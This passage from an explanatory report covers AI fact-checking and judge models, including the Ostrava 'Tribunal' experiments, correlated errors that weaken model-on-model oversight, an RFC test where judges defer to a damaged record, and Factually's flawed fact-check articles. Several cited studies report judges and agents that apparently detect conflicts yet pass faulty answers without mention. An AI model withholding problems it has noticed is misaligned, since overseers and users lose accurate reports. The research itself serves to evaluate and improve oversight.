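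The program's rules caused some of the abstentions. One claim said that tourism forms 24 percent of Kenya's GDP, and the packet gave figures of 10, 10.9 and 8.2 percent. Both Qwen judges and the Gemma judge refuted the claim, but all six Tribunals abstained. In the all-27B Tribunal, both proposers quoted the three figures and the Auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The program then blocked the finding because one of its rules requires the claim to state the period of a numerical comparison, and this claim gives no year. Depending on the Tribunal, such rules blocked between 6 and 15 percent of all proposed findings.

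### What the certificates repaired and damaged

The all-9B Tribunal issued 166 certificates, of which 130 were correct. The 9B judge was right on 121 of the same claims. Replacing the judge's answers with the certificates corrected 16 errors and made seven correct verdicts wrong, raising the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. Before the test, the team had set a limit of two verdicts made wrong for every hundred the judge had right. All six Tribunals exceeded it, with between 3.8 and 5.1 per hundred.

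If a certificate that contradicts the judge counts as a flag, the same counts give a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The 9B judge returned 110 wrong verdicts. The Tribunal contradicted 25 of them, a catch rate of 23 percent. It confirmed 18 with the same wrong label and issued no certificate for the other 67. It also contradicted seven of the 186 correct verdicts, a false alarm rate of about 4 percent. A checker like this seldom contradicts the judge, and the lack of a certificate is weak evidence of whether a verdict is right.

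A certificate can have the correct label but a bad argument. In an earlier trial of the Tribunal, replacement corrected three verdicts, but the researchers read the findings behind them and found that two relied on unsound reasoning. Nobody has yet checked the arguments in the certificates from the 300-claim test. Of those certificates, 77 to 81 percent have the correct label, but the share that also has a sound argument is probably lower.

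### Taking the evidence away

The team then removed the annotators' evidence from the packets and left only distractors, so the right response was usually to abstain. The 9B judge still gave definite verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge did so on 21. The all-9B Tribunal certified 38, and a version with a 27B Auditor certified 25.

One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Its packet included a passage, written for an unrelated claim, about a statement from a prank website called React 365. Both 9B proposers quoted this passage as refuting the claim, and the 9B Auditor agreed that the claim came from a prank website. The program issued a certificate because the quotation was genuine, but a genuine quotation may not concern the claim. The models treated the packet as the relevant record, which can also cause errors when a record is real but incomplete.

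Between 63 and 81 percent of these verdicts matched the answer key, either because a distractor happened to be relevant to the claim or because the model had learned the answer in training. The condition therefore measures how often a model gives a verdict without the intended evidence, not how often it is wrong.

The 27B judge had a higher threshold for giving a definite verdict than the 9B judge, but it was no better at telling a sufficient packet from an empty one. A judge that was better at recognizing missing evidence would abstain more often when the evidence is gone and less often when it is there, but the 27B judge abstained more often in both conditions. When the evidence was removed, the 9B judge's rate of definite verdicts fell from 68 to 14 percent, and the 27B judge's fell from 49 to 7 percent. On d′, a standard measure of how well an observer tells two conditions apart, these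 rates give about 1.5 for the 9B judge and 1.4 for the 27B judge.

### Measuring shared error

Since agreement alone does not reveal shared errors, the Ostrava team subtracted the agreement that accuracy by itself would produce. The measure is called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of claims that both systems get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means the errors coincide no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always fall on the same claims.

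The team's earlier trial gives a clear example. It used 100 other AVeriTeC claims, passages retrieved from archived web pages, and the 9B model as both the judge and every member of the Tribunal. The Tribunal issued 50 certificates:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate right | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Certificate wrong | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

- Observed: c_obs = (25 + 22) / 50 = 0.94
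- Expected: c_exp = 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.50
- Error consistency: κ = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88

All 22 wrong certificates were for claims that the judge also got wrong, and 18 of them gave the same wrong verdict. If the errors had been unrelated, about 11 of the 22 would have been for claims that the judge got right. The Tribunal overturned none of the judge's correct verdicts, but the table suggests that this was because it mostly repeated the judge's reading, rather than because it audited carefully. Its agreement would therefore have made the judge look too accurate.

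The judge in that trial was also weak. It was right on 39 of the 100 claims, while always answering "refuted" would have been right on 60. In the 300-claim test, which had better evidence, κ for the same pairing fell to 0.65, still well above chance.

Error consistency counts two systems as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one says "supported" and the other "not enough information". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, pairs drawn from 71 models did so about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models,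 even from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both answer a mislabeled question correctly are counted as making the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends error consistency to account for different wrong answers and degrees of confidence. Its measure, CAPA, multiplies the probabilities two models assign to each option and adds up the products. Suppose one model gives two options 49 and 51 percent, and another gives them 51 and 49. Their top answers differ, so a simple count would show complete disagreement. Their agreement under CAPA is 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.50, before a correction for chance like the one in κ.

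Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71 percent of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 67 percent, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 percent. Across 130 models, mistakes also became more alike as capability rose. These are correlations on exam questions from early 2025 or before, and they do not show what causes the similarity.

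### Why another model family did not help

A common remedy is to use a second model from a different developer. The Ostrava team tested this by replacing the 27B Qwen Auditor with Gemma and keeping the Qwen proposers. On claims that the 27B Qwen judge had got wrong, 32 of 59 certificates were wrong with the Gemma Auditor, compared with 24 of 52 with the Qwen one. Error consistency with the Qwen judge was also higher with the Gemma Auditor (0.54) than with the Qwen one (0.43). Both differences are the opposite of what the remedy should produce, though neither is statistically clear.

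How a Tribunal's hearing ended depended more on the Auditor than on the models that proposed the findings, so the Tribunal was in effect a second judge that read one quotation at a time. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor ended their hearings the same way on 85 to 95 percent of claims, whichever models had proposed the findings. When the proposers stayed the same and the Auditor changed to a model of a different size, agreement dropped to between 72 and 75 percent.

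Gemma and the 27B Qwen model happened to judge claims very similarly. Their error consistency was 0.78, the highest for any two different models in the study, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. The two Qwen models of different sizes had an error consistency of only 0.52.

Much of this overlap probably comes from both models abstaining too often rather than from shared factual errors. By the published counts, 113 of the 27B judge's 141 wrong verdicts were needless answers of "not enough information", as were 103 of Gemma's 141. Two models that both abstain too often will show high agreement on κ, whoever made them. This is less dangerous than two models endorsing the same false claim, but it means neither is a good check on the other's abstentions.

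Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the more dangerous case directly. They call it false agreement, when two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. With ρ at 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. In this example, a modest improvement in accuracy reduces shared errors more than a modest gain in independence.

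The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are the three researchers' averages for pairs of models within a family and across families. They tested 15 open models on five datasets, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read "true" or "false" from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, false agreement was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another kind, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

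The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The researchers give both models two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8 to 37 percent of the statements that a typical pair jointly accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11 percent were false. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as correct ones.

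### When a second model does help

Other experiments found larger benefits, mostly where the second model was stronger than the first or made different mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. In the earlier example, the judge passed 840 of 1,000 verdicts, and 810 of those were correct. That is 96.4%, compared with the first model's accuracy of 90%, so the gain is 6.4 points.

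Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another family. The New York University team also found that checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. A checker from another family therefore helps if it makes different errors. Gemma did not in the 300-claim test, which may explain why the Ostrava result seems to contradict the New York University finding. The gains in the New York University study were also largest in mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking can be easier than solving, and smaller on tests of factual knowledge, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model it checks.

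A strong checker can make up for a weak first model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used GPT-4o to filter the answers of two Gemma 2 models to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering reduced the 9B model's gap behind the 27B model from 10.3 points to 2.5. But the errors of strong models were much harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake. If fact-checking follows the same pattern, a judge will catch a smaller share of errors when a developer upgrades the fact-checker but not the judge.

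Debate has also produced gains on AVeriTeC. In *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model argued for a claim, another argued against it, and a third moderated and gave the verdict. The paper's motivating example was a claim that 52 percent of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. An existing system had refuted it with a 2008 figure of 36 percent, although it had also retrieved a newer source that gave 52. In a debate, the model assigned to support the claim should be more likely to cite the newer figure.

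The debate system beat earlier methods by 3.0 percent with the annotators' evidence and by 1.8 percent with retrieved evidence. On 500 test claims, that is a gain of about 15 verdicts at most. The gains also depended on training the moderator on debates about AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims. Without that training, the moderator handled complex claims poorly and tended to give neutral verdicts, much as the Ostrava Tribunal abstained. Controlled studies reviewed in the Ostrava paper attribute most of the benefit of debate to a simple majority vote over the models' first answers.

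Differences between models also mattered in the Ostrava test, though they did not correspond to model families. The 27B judge gained the most from replacement, 10 points, when 27B proposers worked with a 9B Auditor. Of the six Tribunals, this one had the lowest error consistency (0.34) with the judge it was correcting. The 27B judge was cautious and benefited from an Auditor that was readier to decide. Even so, the combination reached 186 correct verdicts, the same number as the 9B judge alone, which took 46 seconds per claim.

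### How far the test reaches

Pavlíček and colleagues ran small open models on a single machine, with parameters compressed to four bits each to save memory and step-by-step reasoning switched off. They developed the judge's instructions on the 9B model, which may explain part of its lead. Writing instructions for the 27B model or switching on its reasoning might have made it less reluctant to decide, but the team tested neither. They ran each procedure once, and the sample was too small to detect differences below roughly four to eight points, depending on the comparison. Because the evidence packets were fixed, the result does not apply to a second model that can search for new evidence.

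In June 2026, Chen tested 67 models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on other tasks (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 2026). All 67 gave a wrong answer on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them, and no rule for choosing one model's answer, could have scored above 94.8 percent. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 percent, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7 percent. Programs trained to make that choice scored almost no higher than the best single model. However, when the models in a group were equally good, groups with less similar errors did better. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and none asked a model to weigh a packet of evidence about a disputed claim.

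## A judge given an incomplete record: a test on internet standards

In the 300-claim test, the models saw only the passages in the packet. In practice, a judge often also receives a summary from an earlier step, such as a list of which sources are out of date. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when such a list has gaps. Four judge models read about a document and its replacement, along with a record that wrongly showed the older document as still in force. All four missed replacements that they had caught without the record, and they almost never mentioned a problem.

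### Forty-eight replaced standards

The documents are Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered papers in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards and guidance. When a new RFC replaces an old one, the publisher records the change in a public index. Shah and colleagues used the 29 October 2026 index as their answer key, so they did not have to label anything by hand. They drew 48 replacements at random from the simplest cases, in which a single RFC had replaced the old one and was still in force.

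One of the 48 is RFC 6312, "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment", from July 2011. RFC 6342, with the same title, replaced it a month later. The test asks which document specifies this subject on a given date and supplies an answer for the judge to check. The researchers wrote three answers for each replacement and took a fourth from a different pair of RFCs:

| Item | The answer | Is it correct? |
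|---|---|---|
| Fault | Cites RFC 6312 for 1 October 2026 | No, RFC 6342 had replaced it |
| Control | Cites RFC 6342 for the same date | Yes |
| Date control | Cites RFC 6312 for a date before RFC 6342 existed | Yes |
| Decoy | Cites an older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace, such as RFC 6810 | Yes |

The fault and the date control are the same answer with different dates. A judge that flags every old document will catch the fault but also flag the date control. In a pilot run, an older open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of the 48 faults but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. The decoy tests for a different shortcut, since a judge that flags any document with a newer one beside it will flag the decoy too.

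*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument for such pairs. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit makes no relevant difference, and change it when a small edit matters. The stable judges in the study scored 0.945 on the first requirement and only 0.319 on the second.

### The damaged record and the right reason

For every item, the judge received the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both RFCs. The researchers deleted any sentence in the abstracts saying that one RFC had replaced the other, so the judge had to infer this. In one condition the judge received nothing else, and in another it also received a line from the correct index with the status of the cited RFC.

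The researchers then removed 24 of the 48 replacements from the record at random. The damaged record showed those 24 old RFCs as in force, and the faults that cite them are called gap faults. The judges saw this record in four forms:

1. an "amendment record lookup" with the status "in force"
2. the same lookup with the status "no replacement recorded", which is a true statement about the damaged record
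3. an "unverified note from an automated tagger" with the status "in force"
4. the lookup in its first form, plus a warning that it omits some replacements

The judge had to choose a reason for each objection from a short list. A catch counted only if the judge named the cited RFC and chose replacement by a later document as the reason. A judge that calls the same answer a "content error" has not found the mistake, and an editor following up that objection would look in the wrong place.

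This rule matters even more on correct answers. When the answer cited the current RFC, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised some objection to 22 of 48 answers and Claude Opus 4.5 to 19, but none of these objections was that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have made them look like false alarms about currency. The rule can also lower a catch rate. In the pilot, Gemini saw only the citation, without either text, and objected to all 24 faults, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

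### One answer in every condition

The faulty answer that cites RFC 6312 is hard to catch because that RFC and its replacement have identical abstracts. A judge can infer the replacement only from the same text appearing a month later under a new number. GPT-5.5 and Gemini both inferred it from the texts alone, while Claude and the open model Gemma 4 26B accepted the answer.

When the record line read "in force", all four judges missed the fault, and "no replacement recorded" made no difference. With the unverified note, GPT-5.5 caught the fault again but Gemini did not. With the warning, both caught it. Claude and Gemma missed it in all these conditions. Claude could flag the fault when the record supplied the answer. With the correct index line, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught all 48 faults, and Gemma caught 47.

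### The 24 gap faults

The table gives the number of gap faults that each judge caught, out of 24.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the researchers added the "in force" line, every judge lost catches and gained none. They repeated the comparison with a second random choice of removed links, half of which were also in the first. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

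Some of the judges added little beyond a simple lookup program that flags whatever the record marks as replaced. With the correct record, the program catches all 48 faults and raises no false alarms, so the judges could at best equal it. With the damaged record, it catches only the 24 faults that remain in the record. Given the same damaged record, Gemini caught 25 of the 48 faults, Gemma caught 23, and GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 33.

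Of the 77 gap faults that the judges missed with the "in force" line, they passed 75 without any objection. In one case, the newer document was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", and Gemini still passed an answer that cited RFC 1142.

This silence may be partly due to the reply form, which had no option for reporting a conflict between the record and the texts. When Shah and colleagues later added one, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 gap faults, so it had probably detected many of the conflicts it had left unreported before. Gemma used the option three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never.

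### What the label and the warning changed

Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not restore the lost catches, although 24 items are too few to rule out a small effect. The judges missed replacements even when the record contained no false statement. The unverified label and the warning helped much more. Both brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude most or all of the way back to their results from the texts alone. The improvement is statistically clear for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude, which had lost only eight catches. Gemma recovered very little.

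The false alarms came back too. The next table counts decoys wrongly flagged, out of 48.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that three of the judges switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, instead of weighing one against the other. The results are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. "In force" looks the same whether it is true or results from a gap in the record, so a judge that weighed both sources carefully would also flag more decoys after learning that the record was unreliable.

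When the judges had only the texts, every decoy they flagged had a title nearly identical to the newer RFC's. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 faults in which the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of the 15 in which they differed. The judges seem to have treated resemblance as a sign that one document had replaced the other. This often works for RFCs, which tend to repeat the title and abstract of the document they replace, but it could fail for contracts, because an amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes.

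The published counts allow a rough estimate of when an incomplete record is worth supplying. With the "in force" form, Gemini caught every replacement that was in the record and one in 24 of those that were missing. If a record omits a share g of all replacements, Gemini's catch rate would be 1 − (23/24)g. Given only the texts, Gemini caught 43 out of 48, or 90 percent, so the record raises its catch rate only if it omits fewer than about 11 percent of replacements. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 7 percent for GPT-5.5, 33 percent for Gemma and 37 percent for Claude. A builder who worries more about false alarms than missed faults might accept a less complete record.

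Another option is to keep the record out of the judge's prompt, run the lookup separately and flag an answer if either the judge or the lookup finds a fault. By the same counts, this would have caught 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini, 47 with GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. Giving the judge both the record and the warning caught 46, 47, 41 and 29, respectively. The separate checks would have raised as many false alarms on decoys as a judge given only the texts.

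All these figures come from one collection of documents, one kind of error and four judges, and the hosted models answered each prompt only once. The ranking of the judges is especially uncertain. In the pilot, where a different set of links was removed, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 errors it had caught before the record was added, but in the main test it still caught only 9 of 17. The judges also saw abstracts rather than full documents, and the researchers removed links at random, whereas the gaps in a real record may cluster among recent changes.

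Shah and colleagues had first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, using a record that an AI system had extracted from the documents. Human reviewers disagreed with the AI-built answer key on the outcome of 18 of 60 cases, so the researchers did not use that study as evidence. The reviewers also checked a random sample of 34 links in the extracted record and found that 5 did not describe a change, which shows that real records can contain false entries as well as gaps.

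### From a record to an evidence summary

An AI fact-checker can create the same problem when it passes its own summary to the judge. Suppose it rates the 8 percent cut at Eastmere as supported and adds the note "no later change to the budget found", but it overlooked minutes in the packet showing that the council amended the budget a month later. The note accurately describes what the fact-checker found, just as "no replacement recorded" accurately described the damaged record. A judge that relies on the note may approve the outdated verdict without mentioning the minutes. This is an inference from the RFC test, which did not involve disputed claims or news.

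*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that delegate their reading, comes closer to this case. The researchers altered what 14 models received from their tools and counted how often the wrong content reached the final answer. In one task, a second model summarized documents for the agent, which did not see the originals. When they replaced a main claim in a summary with a false one, the agents repeated it 40.1 percent of the time. In a harder task with questions about long texts, the agents adopted the false claim from the reading report 94.7 percent of the time. A packet judge has an advantage over these agents because it sees the passages as well as the summary, but the RFC test shows that having the passages is not always enough.

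In the search and calculation tasks, the agents warned the user about a conflict in only 4.2 percent of the answers that contained the wrong content, although the models had often detected the problem. The larger of two Qwen 3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 96 percent of the calculation runs where it then reported the wrong result. Labeling a search result as low-reliability reduced adoption only from 75.4 to 70.3 percent, a much weaker effect than the "unverified" label had on GPT-5.5 and Gemini in the RFC test. When Yang and colleagues tried the search task on newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6), each adopted roughly half of the wrong values.

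Judges may be especially quick to accept reassuring notes, such as "in force" or "no later change found". In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. The false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while the false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that a warning about a missing check prompts the model to look for it, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

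The DeepSeek model refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms when a separate call listed the notes one by one for it to check. The researchers then gave the auditing model these results, and its accuracy on flawed code with false assurances rose from 54 to 66 percent. A second model, Qwen-plus, improved from 78 to 84 percent, which could be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64 to 82 percent on the first sample, but the gain on a new sample was too small to distinguish from chance. A fact-checking pipeline could also use a separate check, with one call testing each statement in the summary against the passages before another call judges the verdict.

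### Earlier scores and wrong references

A previous verdict can also influence a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three classes based on compliance with the rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing a label, but only 11.3 percent when it saw the wrong label. The researchers attached a wrong label to the other 219 messages, and GPT-4.1 changed 17 of its 167 correct judgments to match it.

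An instruction to disregard the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on these messages. A similar instruction did not help on a separate task, scoring a summary from 0 to 5. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.43 points when the prompt included a low earlier score, and by 0.46 when the prompt also included an instruction to ignore it. The prompts with an earlier score also stated that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole drop. The warning in the RFC test was different because it identified a specific defect in the record, and the judge could use the texts instead.

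Official-looking documents can have an even larger effect. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how acts of European Union law repeal, extend or correct one another. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6 percent correctly from memory and 92.5 percent with the true documents. With documents altered to suggest a wrong answer, it scored 13.4 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8 percent with the altered documents, but size alone does not explain the difference, since an even smaller Qwen model scored 17.7 percent.

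But judges do not always defer to the material they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. Many judges relied on their own knowledge and rejected answers that matched the wrong one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. GPT-5 followed the instructions much more closely and lost less than three points on each of the four question sets. Ignoring the reference counted as a failure because the task was to grade against it, but a fact-checking judge should reject a wrong reference.

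The judges' own knowledge seems to explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues found that judges resisted a wrong reference most on stable, well-known facts and usually accepted it on facts that change quickly. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted more wrong search results on fast-changing questions. A model may not remember an obscure fact such as the current status of an RFC, and it cannot have learned about this morning's news in training. On such claims, a judge has little knowledge of its own to challenge the fact-checker's summary with.

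## Searches that return nothing useful, and sources that do not exist

The judges in the RFC test were given the right documents, but an AI fact-checker that searches the web may never find them. Factually, a public website, uses language models to extract claims from a user's question. It then runs up to three web searches, passes the top nine pages to two language models, and publishes a summary with links as an article headed "Fact check".

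In autumn 2025, Factually published two such articles about a pastor in Chicago. The first answered the question of whether agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had shot a pastor in October with pepper balls, which are projectiles filled with an irritant powder. The second was about who the pastor was. The nine pages used for the first article covered ICE operations, clergy protests and a CBS reporter whose vehicle was hit by a pepper ball in late September, but none mentioned a pastor being shot.

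The models presented this gap in the search as a finding about the event. The first article called the claim "not supported by the available materials supplied for review". According to the second, no credible reporting in its materials identified such a pastor. It then discussed who might be promoting "a pastor-victim narrative".

The story was easy to find. On October 8, Fox News ran a report with a headline about a video of a federal agent shooting a Chicago pastor in the head with a pepper ball. An assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security also posted about the incident on X. The article had reported finding no pastor at all and did not dispute the month, though coverage in October does not prove that the agent fired in October.

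Read strictly, both articles accurately describe nine pages, but that is a weak defense because Factually chose the pages, and a reader who sees "Fact check" at the top will take the article to be about the event. Factually should have answered "not enough information" and searched again. A packet judge would probably have approved the articles, since nothing in the packet contradicted them. Another AI fact-checker could also pick up the first article as evidence, since it was the second result in a search for "pepper ball Chicago pastor" on the search engine Kagi.

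Factually advises users to check the linked sources, but the links in these articles led only to the pages that didn't cover the story. Media Bias Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, rated Factually "Mostly Factual" on November 20, 2025, and listed no failed fact checks. Its entry praises Factually's sourcing and openness and warns that the service's reliance on AI could cause errors. The entry doesn't report a test of how many verdicts were right.

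### Verdicts from an empty search

Two articles are too few to show how often this happens. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) measured it with GPT-4o in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*. They had the model write 47 news stories from prompts that contained something false, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or the wrong date for a tennis final. They split the stories by hand into 697 claims, checked each one themselves, and found that only 165 were true. GPT-4o then judged every claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five Google results.

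| Outcome | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong verdict | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

With search, GPT-4o abstained far less often. Its correct verdicts rose from 349 to 493 and its wrong ones from 33 to 92, so the share of its verdicts that were correct fell from 91 to 84 percent.

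All of the improvement came from false claims. On true claims, search led GPT-4o to give 31 fewer correct verdicts and 20 more wrong ones. The overall result looks good mainly because three quarters of the claims were false. If half had been true and the model had kept the same rates on true and false claims, search would have raised the share of correct verdicts by about 7 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by about 10.

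Google returned nothing for 114 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were correct. Yao and colleagues suspect that their prompt encouraged this by introducing the search results and then showing an empty list, which the model may have treated as a sign that the claim was false. That guess is usually right in a collection of mostly invented news, but it would do badly on a collection of true, obscure claims.

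An empty search can be real evidence against a claim, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find support if the claim were true. Call that chance s, and suppose for simplicity that a search never finds support for a false claim. If a claim starts with even odds, its probability after an empty search is:

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

For a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, s might be 0.99, which lowers the probability to 1 percent. For a free rave in the town of Watertown, another of the invented stories, s might be 0.3, which leaves the probability at 41 percent. A fact-checker that answers "refuted" in both cases ignores this difference. The value of s depends on the search as well as the event. The Chicago story had wide coverage, so a thorough search would almost certainly have found it. Factually's searches did not, and their failure to find it was much weaker evidence than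 a thorough search's failure would have been.

Irrelevant search results caused more errors than searches that returned nothing. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to a lack of results. In another 11 cases, GPT-4o chose the right label for a wrong reason, and in 10 of those the search had returned irrelevant results or none.

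### What better evidence adds

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, November 2025) reports a much larger test. In it, 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek assessed more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on its six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they did not have enough information.

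The researchers scored the models by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of claims given that label that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it. The two combine into:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In its best set-up, the search version of GPT-4o was right every time it answered "Pants on Fire", a precision of 1.00, but it recognized only 64 percent of the claims with that rating, so its F1 for the label was 0.78. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all six labels. A program that always answered "False", the most common rating, would match PolitiFact on 31 percent of the claims, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.08.

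The table shows the scores of six models. Dashes mark models that the team did not test with search.

| Model | Alone | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
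| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning helped only a little. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek's standard model, while the Gemini reasoning model scored slightly lower than its standard version. Scores in the first column are low partly because the scale has separate ratings for "False" and "Pants on Fire", which differ only in degree. A model can miss the exact rating and still be right that a claim is false.

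Search helped OpenAI's models a great deal and Google's not at all. The search version of GPT-4o, when working without summaries, linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of 6,137 answers, and none led to the matching article. Much of GPT-4o's gain may therefore come from finding a verdict that professionals had already published. That is a sensible way to check an old claim, but it doesn't help with a new one. In August 2026, Full Fact also found that Grok and a Gemini model answered some questions correctly by citing Full Fact's own fact-checks once these were online.

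The curated summaries made the task easier still. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize each PolitiFact article and added the article's verdict to the end. For each claim, a retrieval program then picked the six summaries closest to it in meaning. In 98 percent of cases, these included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim, so the model needed only to find that summary and copy its rating. The smallest Llama model still scored only 0.38.

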